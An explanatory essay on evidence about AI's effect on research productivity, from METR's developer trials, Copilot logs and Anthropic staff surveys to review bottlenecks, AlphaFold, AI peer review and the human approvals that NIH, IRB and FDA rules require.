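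The trial was small, and its participants knew their projects so well that they needed less help than most programmers. It is now mainly of historical interest, because much better coding agents came out soon afterwards.

METR (2026) describes a second trial, begun in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones did more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both results are compatible with no effect, because the margin of error runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the original group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one.

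METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial was missing many of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. People who used several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

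*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the people and tasks missing from the experiment. It estimates a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high figure. METR calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the gain. It is considering shorter, better-paid trials because fewer and fewer programmers will agree to work without AI for long.

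### Less email, the same meetings

A much larger experiment recorded how people spent their working time, though most were not researchers. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half, chosen at random, got Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to email, meeting and document software. The software logged their activity, so the results don't depend on workers' memories.

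Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 of these hours and answered about as many conversations as before. They also gained almost four hours a week of email-free time in blocks of at least 30 minutes. The average saving for everyone with access, including people who hardly used it, was 1.3 hours a week.

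The time people spent in meetings did not change, and they did not take charge of noticeably more documents. Dillon and colleagues think this is because people can change their email habits on their own, but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting or divide up work differently. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found that time in meetings fell significantly at some firms and rose significantly at about as many others, so meeting time may have changed at individual firms even though the average did not.

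The logs don't show what people worked on. Someone could have used an hour without email for a difficult analysis or for reading the news. Most of the team that ran the study work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. The AI they studied was also much weaker than today's.

### What people report about themselves

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, when their best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. This included documentation, additional tests, interactive charts and small repairs that people had been putting off.

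These numbers imply that about 16% of all their work was new. If that is a share of their output, about half of the 50% gain came from this new work, and they did only about 26% more of the work they would have done anyway.

The calculation is rough because respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* chose from ranges, such as getting 40–60% more done in the same time. The survey was not anonymous, and enthusiastic users may have been more likely to reply.

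In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without any AI. The question asked only about the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless, so the answers should not include side projects. But Anthropic suspects that many people didn't consider the definition carefully, and it expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that someone outside the company should interview employees, focusing on those who understand exactly what the question means.

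There is much less evidence about scientists outside AI companies. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

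These medians are for the whole group, and respondents had been programming for an average of 12 years, so we probably can't learn much from the survey about scientists who work mainly at a laboratory bench. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR looked more closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public work by only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

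### Why estimates exceed measurements

Converting the results to a common scale makes the differences easier to see:

| People | AI used | Source of the figure | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 open-source developers | Early 2025 | Timed tasks | 0.84 times as fast |
| The same 16 | Early 2025 | Own estimate | 1.2 times as fast |
| 10 of the 16 | Late 2025 | Timed tasks | 1.2 times as fast |
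| 47 new developers | Late 2025 | Timed tasks | 1.04 times as fast |
| 132 Anthropic staff | August 2025 | Own estimate | 1.5 times as productive |
| 349 technical workers | Early 2026 | Own estimate | 3 times as fast, 1.4–2 times the value |
| 130 Anthropic research staff | March 2026 | Own estimate | 4 times the output |

Some of the gap must come from better models, since the highest estimates are from 2026 and all the timed tasks are from 2025. But better models can't explain the first two rows, where the same people did the same tasks and misjudged their speed by about 40 percentage points. They may have misjudged it because AI makes tedious work more pleasant. Anthropic's staff said they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves, and an hour of such work may feel longer than an hour of instructing an AI.

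Estimates can also leave out work that comes later. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate, from 100,000 conversations, that Claude cut the time for a task by about 80%, from an average of about 90 minutes. This doesn't count the time people spent checking and correcting the results afterwards. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude and 30 more minutes to check, the saving drops from 80% to 47%. The paper mentions earlier randomised trials that found savings of 14% to 56%, and some that found a loss.

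People also change what they do when AI makes some tasks faster, and this can inflate even an honest and accurate estimate. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents, which take an hour each, and changing code, which takes five hours per change. AI then cuts the time per code change to one hour, and the engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work.

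The work the engineer now does in an 8-hour day would have taken 24 hours without AI, so the engineer can truthfully report working three times as fast. But the work the engineer used to do in a day would now take 4.8 hours, which is only 1.67 times as fast. The gain in value lies between these two figures, at about 2.2 times if the elasticity of substitution between documents and code is 1.

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something people do only because AI has made it quick. A beautiful interactive chart that would have taken a week by hand adds a week to the estimated time saved, even if it hardly helps the research. Epoch AI found a similar problem when it used AI models to estimate how long the work of 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have taken without AI. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced code that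 was estimated to take an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

### Four times faster at half the work

Suppose AI makes a researcher four times as fast at coding, which used to take half of her 40-hour week, and no faster at anything else. How she should divide her time depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and her other work:

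| σ | Hours of coding | Hours of other work | Code produced | Research produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 8 | 32 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 13 | 27 | 2.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 32 | 8 | 6.4 times | 2.5 times |

Her research output never rises fourfold, even though she always makes the best use of her time. If the tasks were needed in fixed proportions and she kept coding for 20 hours, she would produce four times as much code but no more research.

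The table also shows how time diaries could help measure σ. If σ is well below 1, we would expect researchers to spend a smaller share of their time on the tasks that AI speeds up. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, uses similar equations to interpret an eightfold increase in the code that each Anthropic contributor merged per day. If coding used to take half their time and AI sped up nothing else, each person's research output would have risen to about 2.8 times its earlier level. This result hardly changes for values of σ between 0.5 and 2.

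A low σ would have led people to code for fewer hours, so they could have produced eight times as much code only by becoming extremely fast. At σ = 0.5, they would have had to code 23 times as fast as before and spend 17% of their time on it. With fixed proportions, they would have had no use for more than twice as much code. Kwa considers numbers more extreme than those at σ = 0.5 implausible and concludes that σ between coding and other research work is at least 0.5.

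But this assumes that people write code only when it is the best use of their time, and that each line is worth as much as before. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, although that estimate is very uncertain. One version of Kwa's model corrects for this and gives a gain of 1.8 to 2.1 times, though his central estimate is about 2.5. If Anthropic's staff also write a lot of code they don't need, the gain could be smaller still, and the argument against a low σ would fail.

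Even a true fourfold gain for each researcher would not make AI progress four times as fast, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb that a 2.8-fold gain in research labour makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. By the same rule, a fourfold gain would make it about 2.1 times as fast. But in April 2026, Anthropic said that AI was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of its progress. If the rule is roughly right, the median answer in the March poll was too high.

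### Where the freed hours go

Anthropic's 2025 survey did not establish whether staff used the time they saved for more engineering, other work, checking Claude's output or leisure. For most kinds of coding task, they reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. A σ close to 1 would produce this pattern, whereas people would cut their coding time sharply if σ were low. But programmers may also keep coding because they enjoy it, or because their employer has not given them other responsibilities.

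In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), 66% of AI users said that AI had let them do more high-value work. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this answer, and respondents decided which work was valuable. The extra hours without email in Dillon and colleagues' experiment are better evidence that people gained time for such work, but they don't show whether people used the time for it.

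Supervising AI takes up some of the time saved. One Anthropic employee estimated that at least 70% of their work had become reviewing and revising code rather than writing it. Platformer describes a study by the software company Workday in which longer reviews of AI-generated content cancelled out much of the time employees reported saving.

When AI saves one person time, someone else often has to check the result. If a programmer saves five hours and a colleague needs three extra hours for review, the team gains only two hours, but a survey of the programmer would record five. This may be common. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports data on 22,000 developers, collected by Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking such work. By May 2026, review time and the number of bugs per developer had both grown several times faster than individual output.

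Some of the time goes to new projects, which can be more valuable than the term "Cadillac task" suggests. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so without Claude nobody would have attempted it and the company would have lived with the errors. The project therefore shouldn't be counted as four years saved.

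There is little evidence on whether people take the saved time as leisure. Regular Copilot users spent about 50 minutes less per week on email outside working hours, and some of them may have taken that time off, which would not add to the number of effective researchers.

### The study that MIT disowned

For a few months, laboratory science seemed to have a detailed answer. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at MIT, released a paper about an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, he claimed that teams with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. He also claimed that AI took over much of the work of generating ideas and that scientists spent more of their time judging its suggestions, which would have been a clear case of reallocation.

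MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025) announced that the university had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and had asked for its withdrawal. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists acknowledged in the paper, had raised concerns about it. They said that nobody should rely on its findings. MIT has not published the results of its investigation, citing student privacy, so outsiders can't tell from its statement exactly what was wrong.

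By then, other researchers were already citing the paper. A version of Dillon and colleagues' paper dated ten days before MIT's announcement listed it among the few studies of AI in real workplaces. Later reviews and forecasts could still draw on its numbers indirectly.

All of its main claims now lack sound evidence, including the reported increases in materials, patents and products. The shift from generating ideas to judging them is plausible, and some programmers at Anthropic describe something similar. But programmers can often test a suggestion within minutes, whereas materials scientists may have to make a sample first, so the two groups may divide their time differently.

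### Skills, junior researchers and attention

Some of the 53 Anthropic employees interviewed in 2025 worried that they were losing skills. Someone who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of unrelated code and gradually learns how the whole system works. Claude often goes straight to the problem, so the person learns less about the system.

People need coding skills to notice when Claude's code is wrong, but they may lose those skills by letting Claude write it. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", and it could make the remaining human tasks a tighter bottleneck. Some of its employees occasionally did a task without Claude to stay in practice. Others were not worried, either because they could test more ideas and learn faster with AI or because they didn't expect to need the old skills again.

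The risk may be greater for people early in their careers. One senior engineer said he could use AI safely because he usually knew what the answer should look like, which he had learned by doing the work "the hard way". Junior staff would have to make a deliberate effort to learn this.

Researchers also ask their colleagues fewer questions. One employee estimated that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came to him less often, but thought they were getting better answers and learning faster. Junior researchers may get help with more problems but less advice on questions they hadn't thought to ask, such as whether their project is worth doing. It is hard to know which effect is larger. If their judgement suffers, this may not become visible until they run their own projects, long after the gain in output.

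AI can also break up people's attention. Developers in METR's second trial often worked on something unrelated while they waited for an agent to finish, and some Anthropic employees always have several copies of Claude running. If a researcher supervises five agents and each requires her input every 25 minutes, she is interrupted every five minutes on average. But Copilot made people's attention to email less fragmented, so the effect depends largely on how people use AI.

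The evidence for these drawbacks is weak. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded, all at one unusual company, and did not test their skills. A better study would randomly assign new researchers to work with or without AI for a year, then test both groups on unaided work and on finding errors in AI's work. It might be difficult to find enough people willing to work without AI, as METR discovered.

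## Does faster work produce more finished results?

Researchers who save time can write more code and papers, but someone usually has to review the work before others can rely on it. Suppose a group of reviewers can handle 10 items a week, and AI doubles the number they receive from 8 to 16. They now finish 10 a week instead of 8, and the other 6 join a queue. After a year, the queue holds about 300 items, and a new one waits about 30 weeks.

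*Pass-through* is the share of a gain at one step that appears in finished results. In this example, submissions rose by 100% and completed reviews by 25%, so the pass-through is 25%. The extra reviews all came from the reviewers' spare capacity. If submissions doubled again, to 32, the reviewers would still finish 10, so none of the second gain would pass through.

The reviewers could shorten the queue by recruiting help, working faster, turning away weak submissions after a quick look, or approving items without reading them closely. Some of these would also change what passing review means, so the count of finished items can rise because people are checking them less carefully.

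### From lines of code to released software

The best measurements of pass-through come from software, because programmers leave a record of almost every step. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

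The tools were of three kinds: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. Developers who had adopted all three did this much at each stage, compared with no AI:

| Stage | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
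| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Pass-through depends on which step it is measured from. Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, so the pass-through from commits to releases was about 17%. Measured from lines of code, it would be less than 2%, but many of those lines may have been unnecessary.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. If the two had equal weight at the start and human effort stayed the same, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the next stage's output would double.

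The estimate of 0.25 is lower than the values economists have borrowed for research, and it conflicts with Kwa's argument that σ is at least 0.5. However, it compares successive stages of software production, while Kwa's compares coding with the rest of a researcher's work. The 0.25 could also be too low if developers had not yet moved their time from writing code to reviewing and releasing it.

Counting releases may miss some progress, because each release may now contain more improvements than before. The study also omits software that companies write for their own use. To see whether people were benefiting more from new software, Demirer and colleagues looked at the Apple, Google and Chrome app stores and at SourceForge, a site for downloading programs. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply on two of the four sites and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new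 apps in their first three months has not risen on any of them, and a larger share of new apps never get even a modest audience.

The extra apps may be bad, or people may need more time to discover them. People also have limited time for apps, so better ones could replace others without increasing total use. The result is good evidence that more software has not led to more use, but weaker evidence that the extra software is worthless.

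### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that he wanted AI to double productivity within a year. His measure of productivity was the number of pull requests each engineer merged into the company's code. The company did not limit how much AI its engineers could use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

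In the tenth month after the announcement, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly figure for early 2025. AI may not account for all of that rise. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same month and attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Two other methods gave estimates of only about 14% and 18% for the average effect of adopting AI. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, but these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

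The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. However, the company as a whole had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before and only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%.

In early 2025, about 39 of every 100 pull requests received a written comment from a human reviewer. By April 2026, there were about 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 65 of the 310 received one. The number without a written human comment rose from about 61 to about 245. Written human reviews grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and most of the additional pull requests received none. The share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

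There was no obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. But a high merge rate is less reassuring when reviewers approve more work without comment, and neither measure would detect code gradually becoming harder to maintain. The number of bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than the number that added features. He and colleagues could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

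The company's target also measured pull requests rather than finished products. In Demirer and colleagues' data, pull requests rose 2.5-fold while releases rose by only 30%, so a company could double its pull requests and still deliver far less than twice as much to customers.

Human review is also a bottleneck at Anthropic, and it may become one for many other programmers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that GitHub received about a billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that people made with AI in the open-source projects it examines closed without explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for a project got approval faster and with less scrutiny than its core members.

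### What AlphaFold changed

Finding a protein's structure used to be one of the slow steps in biology, because doing it by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, AlphaFold's makers released predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins at once. Hill and Stein (2026) studied what happened after the release in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*.

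After AlphaFold's release, biologists went on solving protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate, but they used its predictions in that work. Scientists have to convert data from X-ray experiments into a three-dimensional model, which is easier if they can start from the structure of a similar protein. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that for proteins with no similar solved structure, the use of a starting structure rose by 21 percentage points. By the end of 2024, more than half of these structures started from an AlphaFold prediction.

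Making experiments easier did not lead to more of them. Hill and Stein suggest that researchers' incentives may be one reason, since tenured scientists may prefer to continue the work they trained for. Scientists may also not yet trust the predictions enough to do without experiments.

Google DeepMind (2025), which made AlphaFold, cites a more favourable analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab (2025), which suggests that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more new experimental structures. Both findings could be true if AlphaFold users submitted more structures while other researchers submitted fewer. But Hill and Stein mention evidence that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, so it may not have caused all of the 40% difference.

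To measure the effect on other research, Hill and Stein compared proteins with and without an experimental structure before AlphaFold. Only about 8% of the 570,000 proteins in their data had one. Basic research on proteins without one increased by 16–25% relative to research on the 8%, and by more than 35% by 2024.

These are relative increases, so they do not show how much the total grew. If each group had started with 100 papers, a 20% relative increase could mean 120 papers in one group and 100 in the other, or about 109 and 91, with no increase in the total. The study is therefore better evidence that AlphaFold changed what biologists work on than that it made biology faster.

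Hill and Stein found no increase at the next stage of research, in published experiments testing whether potential drugs bind to the newly predicted proteins. Their data are noisy, and drug companies keep many such experiments private. Still, the result makes sense, because a company that knows a protein's shape may not yet know whether the protein has anything to do with a disease. Biologists have to find that out first, and the growth in basic research suggests that they have begun to.

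### If drug discovery took no time

AlphaFold removes most of the work from one task, whereas some AI companies hope to speed up drug discovery as a whole. Suppose a new drug takes five years to get from the first idea to the first dose in a person, then seven more years to get through trials and regulatory review. If AI eliminated the first five years, the total would fall from twelve years to seven, or by 42%.

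Saving five years would be extremely valuable to patients who needed the drug. But it would not by itself lead to more new drugs each year. Suppose companies can afford to start trials of 100 candidates a year and 10% of them succeed, giving 10 new drugs. If AI finds twice as many equally good candidates, the companies still test 100 and get 10 drugs. If AI instead finds better candidates, of which 15% succeed, they get 15.

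When trials are the bottleneck, finding more candidates doesn't increase the number of successful drugs, but raising the candidates' success rate increases it proportionally. So the most informative number about AI in drug discovery would be the share of its candidates that succeed in trials, compared with similar candidates that people found without it. This takes a long time to measure. Among 20 candidates, a 10% success rate would give two successes on average and a 15% rate would give three, a difference that could easily be chance.

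There is not yet enough evidence from AlphaFold to estimate this number. Hill and Stein consider it too early to expect drugs developed from its predictions to be in trials, let alone on the market. Under the assumptions above, even a perfect discovery system introduced today would not increase the number of approved drugs for seven years, because any drug approved before then would already be in trials today.

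### More papers for the same reviewers

Scientists who use AI publish more, though it isn't clear how much of the difference AI causes. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, *Science*, 2025) looked for signs of AI writing in the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review. On arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, authors who began showing signs of AI use then posted 36% more papers than similar authors who showed none. The increases were 53% in biology and 60% in the social sciences.

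The largest gains, up to 89%, went to researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia, who presumably found writing in English hardest. This suggests that AI removed a real obstacle. But authors count as AI users only once they post a paper that shows signs of AI, which is more likely when they are entering a productive period anyway, so the measured gains may be too high. The data also end in June 2024, before better models were released.

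*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, a larger study by Hao, Xu and colleagues in *Nature*, covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences since 1980. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. Most of this AI was older machine learning that analyses data rather than language models that write text. Scientists with the skills and money to use AI may have been more productive anyway, although a difference remained when the study compared people with similar early careers.

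Research with AI also covered a range of topics about 5% narrower, and the scientists who built on it engaged with one another 22% less. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards topics that already have plenty of data. AlphaFold seems to have done the reverse, by supplying data on proteins that few people had studied. So the effect on breadth may depend on whether a tool needs existing data or creates new data.

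More papers mean more work for reviewers. The AAAI conference, one of the largest in AI, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, up from about 15,000 for 2025. In response, it recruited over 28,000 people to review papers and oversee the process, almost three times as many as the year before. AI-written papers may not be the main cause of such growth. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that only 9% of submissions to ICLR, another AI conference, were more than half AI-generated.

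At Organization Science, a management journal, AI does seem to be the main cause of the rise in submissions. The journal's *More Versus Better, Part III* says submissions have risen by 42% since ChatGPT launched, mostly because of AI-generated text that is worse than human writing. Editors reject most AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers, which protects the reviewers but still takes up the editors' time. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging crisis in peer review.

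If editors can't recognise weak papers quickly, faster writing can reduce the number of good papers that get published. Suppose a journal used to receive 8 papers a week, of which 4 deserved publication, and its reviewers could handle 10. It now receives 16, of which 5 deserve publication. If the reviewers get a random 10 of them, they will see about 3 of the good ones, so the journal will publish fewer good papers than before even though scientists are writing more of them.

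Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a journal or at a conference if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they showed such signs. Complex, polished prose was never a very good guide to the quality of research, but it helped editors decide quickly which papers deserved attention. They are losing that help as the number of submissions grows.

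### Can AI do the reviewing?

AI is now cheap and fast enough to review every paper at a large conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes a trial at the 2026 AAAI conference in which an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review, in less than a day and for under $1 per paper. The system examined each paper in several stages, then criticised and revised its own review. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for related work.

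In 5,834 questionnaires, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The AI's biggest advantage was in finding technical errors, where it scored 0.67 points higher on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews were worse at separating important problems from minor ones, and they contained more technical errors and slightly more suggestions that were unhelpful.

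About 47% of the reviewers and senior committee members who responded said that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed points a person would probably have caught. This supports using both AI and human reviewers. But the survey was voluntary, and the people who built the system ran it. It also measured how good the reviews seemed to respondents, not whether conferences accept better papers when they use AI reviews. Only 14% of these respondents said that the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

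The trial also did not save anyone work. The AI gave no scores or recommendations, and every paper still had at least two human reviewers, who now had an additional review to read. For a conference to handle more papers, AI would have to replace some human reviews or help people write them faster. According to the journal Organization Science, more than 30% of its reviews already show some AI involvement. *Fighting Fire with Fire* proposes making AI an official part of peer review by training a language model to act as a frontline reviewer.

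According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic responded to its bottleneck in code review by having a team of Claude instances review the code. Boris Cherny, who works at the company, thinks that automating one stage moves the bottleneck to another. As an example of what is now possible, he said that one developer had used Claude to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in a different programming language in six days. He estimated that a human team would have needed about a year.

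If that is right, almost all of the gain in writing speed carried over to a large finished piece of work. But a rewrite is unusually favourable because the old program shows what the new one should do. A reviewer of a new scientific claim has no such reference. Even for code, Anthropic estimates that automatic review would have missed most of the bugs behind the company's past incidents.

### Slow or low?

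Companies that bought computers between the 1970s and the 1990s often gained little until they had reorganised their work and taught people new skills. If AI follows the same pattern, its pass-through is low today mainly because organisations have not had time to adapt. Evidence from the company that He and colleagues studied partly supports this. Developers there produced about 1.5 times as many pull requests three months after they started using AI and twice as many after nine. A study that stopped at three months would have missed half of the increase. AlphaFold's effect on basic research also grew from year to year.

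However, that company adapted largely by having people examine less of the code. Its reviewers commented on about the same number of pull requests each month as before. If commenting on more of them would have prevented mistakes, some of the increase in output is not a real gain. But even before the increase, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, so much of the old reviewing may have been a formality that the company could safely drop.

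How far pass-through can rise depends on what causes the delay. A conference can change its review process within a year, and a company can teach its staff to use AI review. Such changes can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. Scientists might eventually replace some trials with other kinds of evidence, but they would first have to show that the replacement works.

Pass-through can also stay low while organisations adapt quickly, if AI improves even faster. Suppose the amount of work submitted for review doubles every year and the capacity to review it grows by 50% a year. After three years, reviewers can handle more than three times as much as at the start but receive eight times as much. An economist measuring pass-through each year would see it fall and might conclude that the reviewers had failed to adapt.

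Following the same developers for longer would help show whether releases eventually catch up with commits, which would mean that the extra commits were just slow to lead to releases. Developers who started using autocomplete in 2022 have had the most time to change how they work. Demirer and colleagues found a 36% increase in commits and a 10% increase in releases with autocomplete. Many of these early users have since adopted agents as well, so the comparison would need to include people who kept to autocomplete, and few of them may be left.

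## Where must a human approve or sign?

Rules require some of the human reviews that slow down AI-assisted research, and similar rules apply throughout a project. A scientist has to sign the grant application, a committee has to approve the animal studies, and a doctor usually has to take responsibility for the patients in a trial. People will have to do these tasks until the rules change, however capable AI becomes.

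Suppose a team at an American university has used AI to design a gene therapy for a liver disease. The team wants public money to test the therapy in mice and then in people, and it hopes to publish the results and get a patent.

### Applying for the money

The team applies to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Two people must take responsibility for the application. The *principal investigator* directs the project, and an *authorized organization representative* signs for the university. According to NIH's *Recipient Staff*, the representative's signature makes the university accountable for the money and for carrying out the project. The representative should also make sure the application is the investigator's own original work.

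An investigator applying for an NIH grant must certify that the application is true, complete and accurate to the best of her knowledge, and that she accepts responsibility for the project's scientific conduct. She must also acknowledge that false statements can bring criminal, civil or administrative penalties. This signature used to go to NIH, but NIH (2006) told universities to collect and keep it themselves, with a separate signature and date for each application. Georgia Tech's *eRouting Addendum for NIH Grant Applications* (2026), a form for the university's investigators, quotes the same requirement from NIH's policy.

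Two newer NIH rules respond directly to AI. NIH (2025) does not accept an application as the applicant's original idea if AI substantially developed the application or any section of it. The notice gives no threshold for "substantially", and it is unclear whose idea NIH would consider the therapy to be if AI designed it and the investigator wrote every word of the application herself. NIH also accepts only six applications a year from each investigator, because AI tools had enabled some to submit more than 40 in a single round.

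British funders allow more. Wellcome's *Funders joint statement*, which seven organisations revised in June 2026, lets applicants use AI to develop hypotheses and analyse data, but not to generate an application, or a section of one, "without human involvement". UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder, expects applicants to disclose substantial uses of AI but not translation or help with English. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* also bans generative AI from interviews. Since October 2026, UKRI has been using more interviews and other in-person checks for higher-risk awards, which should make it harder to submit a project that nobody on the team understands.

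### Who judges the application

Under federal regulations, no official can award an NIH grant until a peer review group has made recommendations about its scientific merit, though these are generally only advisory (eCFR, *What matters must be reviewed for grants?*). NIH must choose reviewers for qualities such as their education, research experience and honours, criteria that plainly describe a person (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025). Another person, a grants management officer, signs the award (NIH, *Prior Approval Requirements*).

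Each application to NIH goes to at least three reviewers, who write separate critiques, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). The reviewers can't use generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. The ban is meant to protect confidentiality, according to NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023), because a reviewer would have to give the AI the applicant's unpublished ideas without knowing where those ideas might end up. NIH (2026) restated the ban in May.

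Other funders have different rules. The *Notice to Research Community* from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of American science, forbids reviewers to upload proposals to "non-approved" AI tools but does not rule out approved ones. Australia's national funder of health research, NHMRC (2026), lets reviewers improve their wording with AI but requires them to evaluate and score applications themselves.

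Human review takes a lot of time. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications for the January 2027 funding round, one of three a year. At three critiques per application, reviewers will write at least 105,000 critiques. If each takes five hours, that is 525,000 hours, about the time 290 people work in a year.

To cope, NIH has kept the three critiques but reduced the share of applications that panels discuss from about 50% to 30–35%. NSF instead reduced the number of critiques. Its *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) set a minimum of two reviewers, down from the previous norm of three, and allows one of them to be NSF staff. NSF wanted to reduce reviewers' workload and clear bottlenecks. With two reviews per proposal, the same reviewers can handle up to 50% more proposals.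 Both agencies made these changes by administrative notice, without replacing anyone with AI.

### Committees for mice, genes and patients

Even with its grant, the team can't begin the mouse studies until the university's animal committee approves them. For research with NIH money, federal policy requires the committee to have at least five members, including a veterinarian, a scientist with experience of animal research, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the university. One member can approve a study for the committee if no other member asks for the full committee to discuss it. The committee also has to inspect the animal facilities every six months.

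The therapy contains engineered DNA, so the team also needs a biosafety committee. NIH's guidelines require the committee to have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. Since June 2025, institutions have had to publish these committees' meeting minutes.

For studies of people, most federal agencies that fund research follow the Common Rule, a shared regulation that requires more human review when the risk is greater. It requires approval from an *institutional review board* with at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. A majority of the board must meet to consider a study with more than minimal risk, such as a trial of a new gene therapy. The chair or one experienced member can approve many low-risk studies alone, and others, such as most anonymous surveys, are exempt. A revision that took effect in 2019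 also ended yearly re-approval for most low-risk studies.

### Running the trial

Under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, a *sponsor*, usually a company or university, takes responsibility for the whole drug trial. Each *investigator* signs a commitment to conduct or supervise the work personally. The trial can start 30 days after the sponsor applies to the FDA, unless the agency clears it sooner or puts it on hold.

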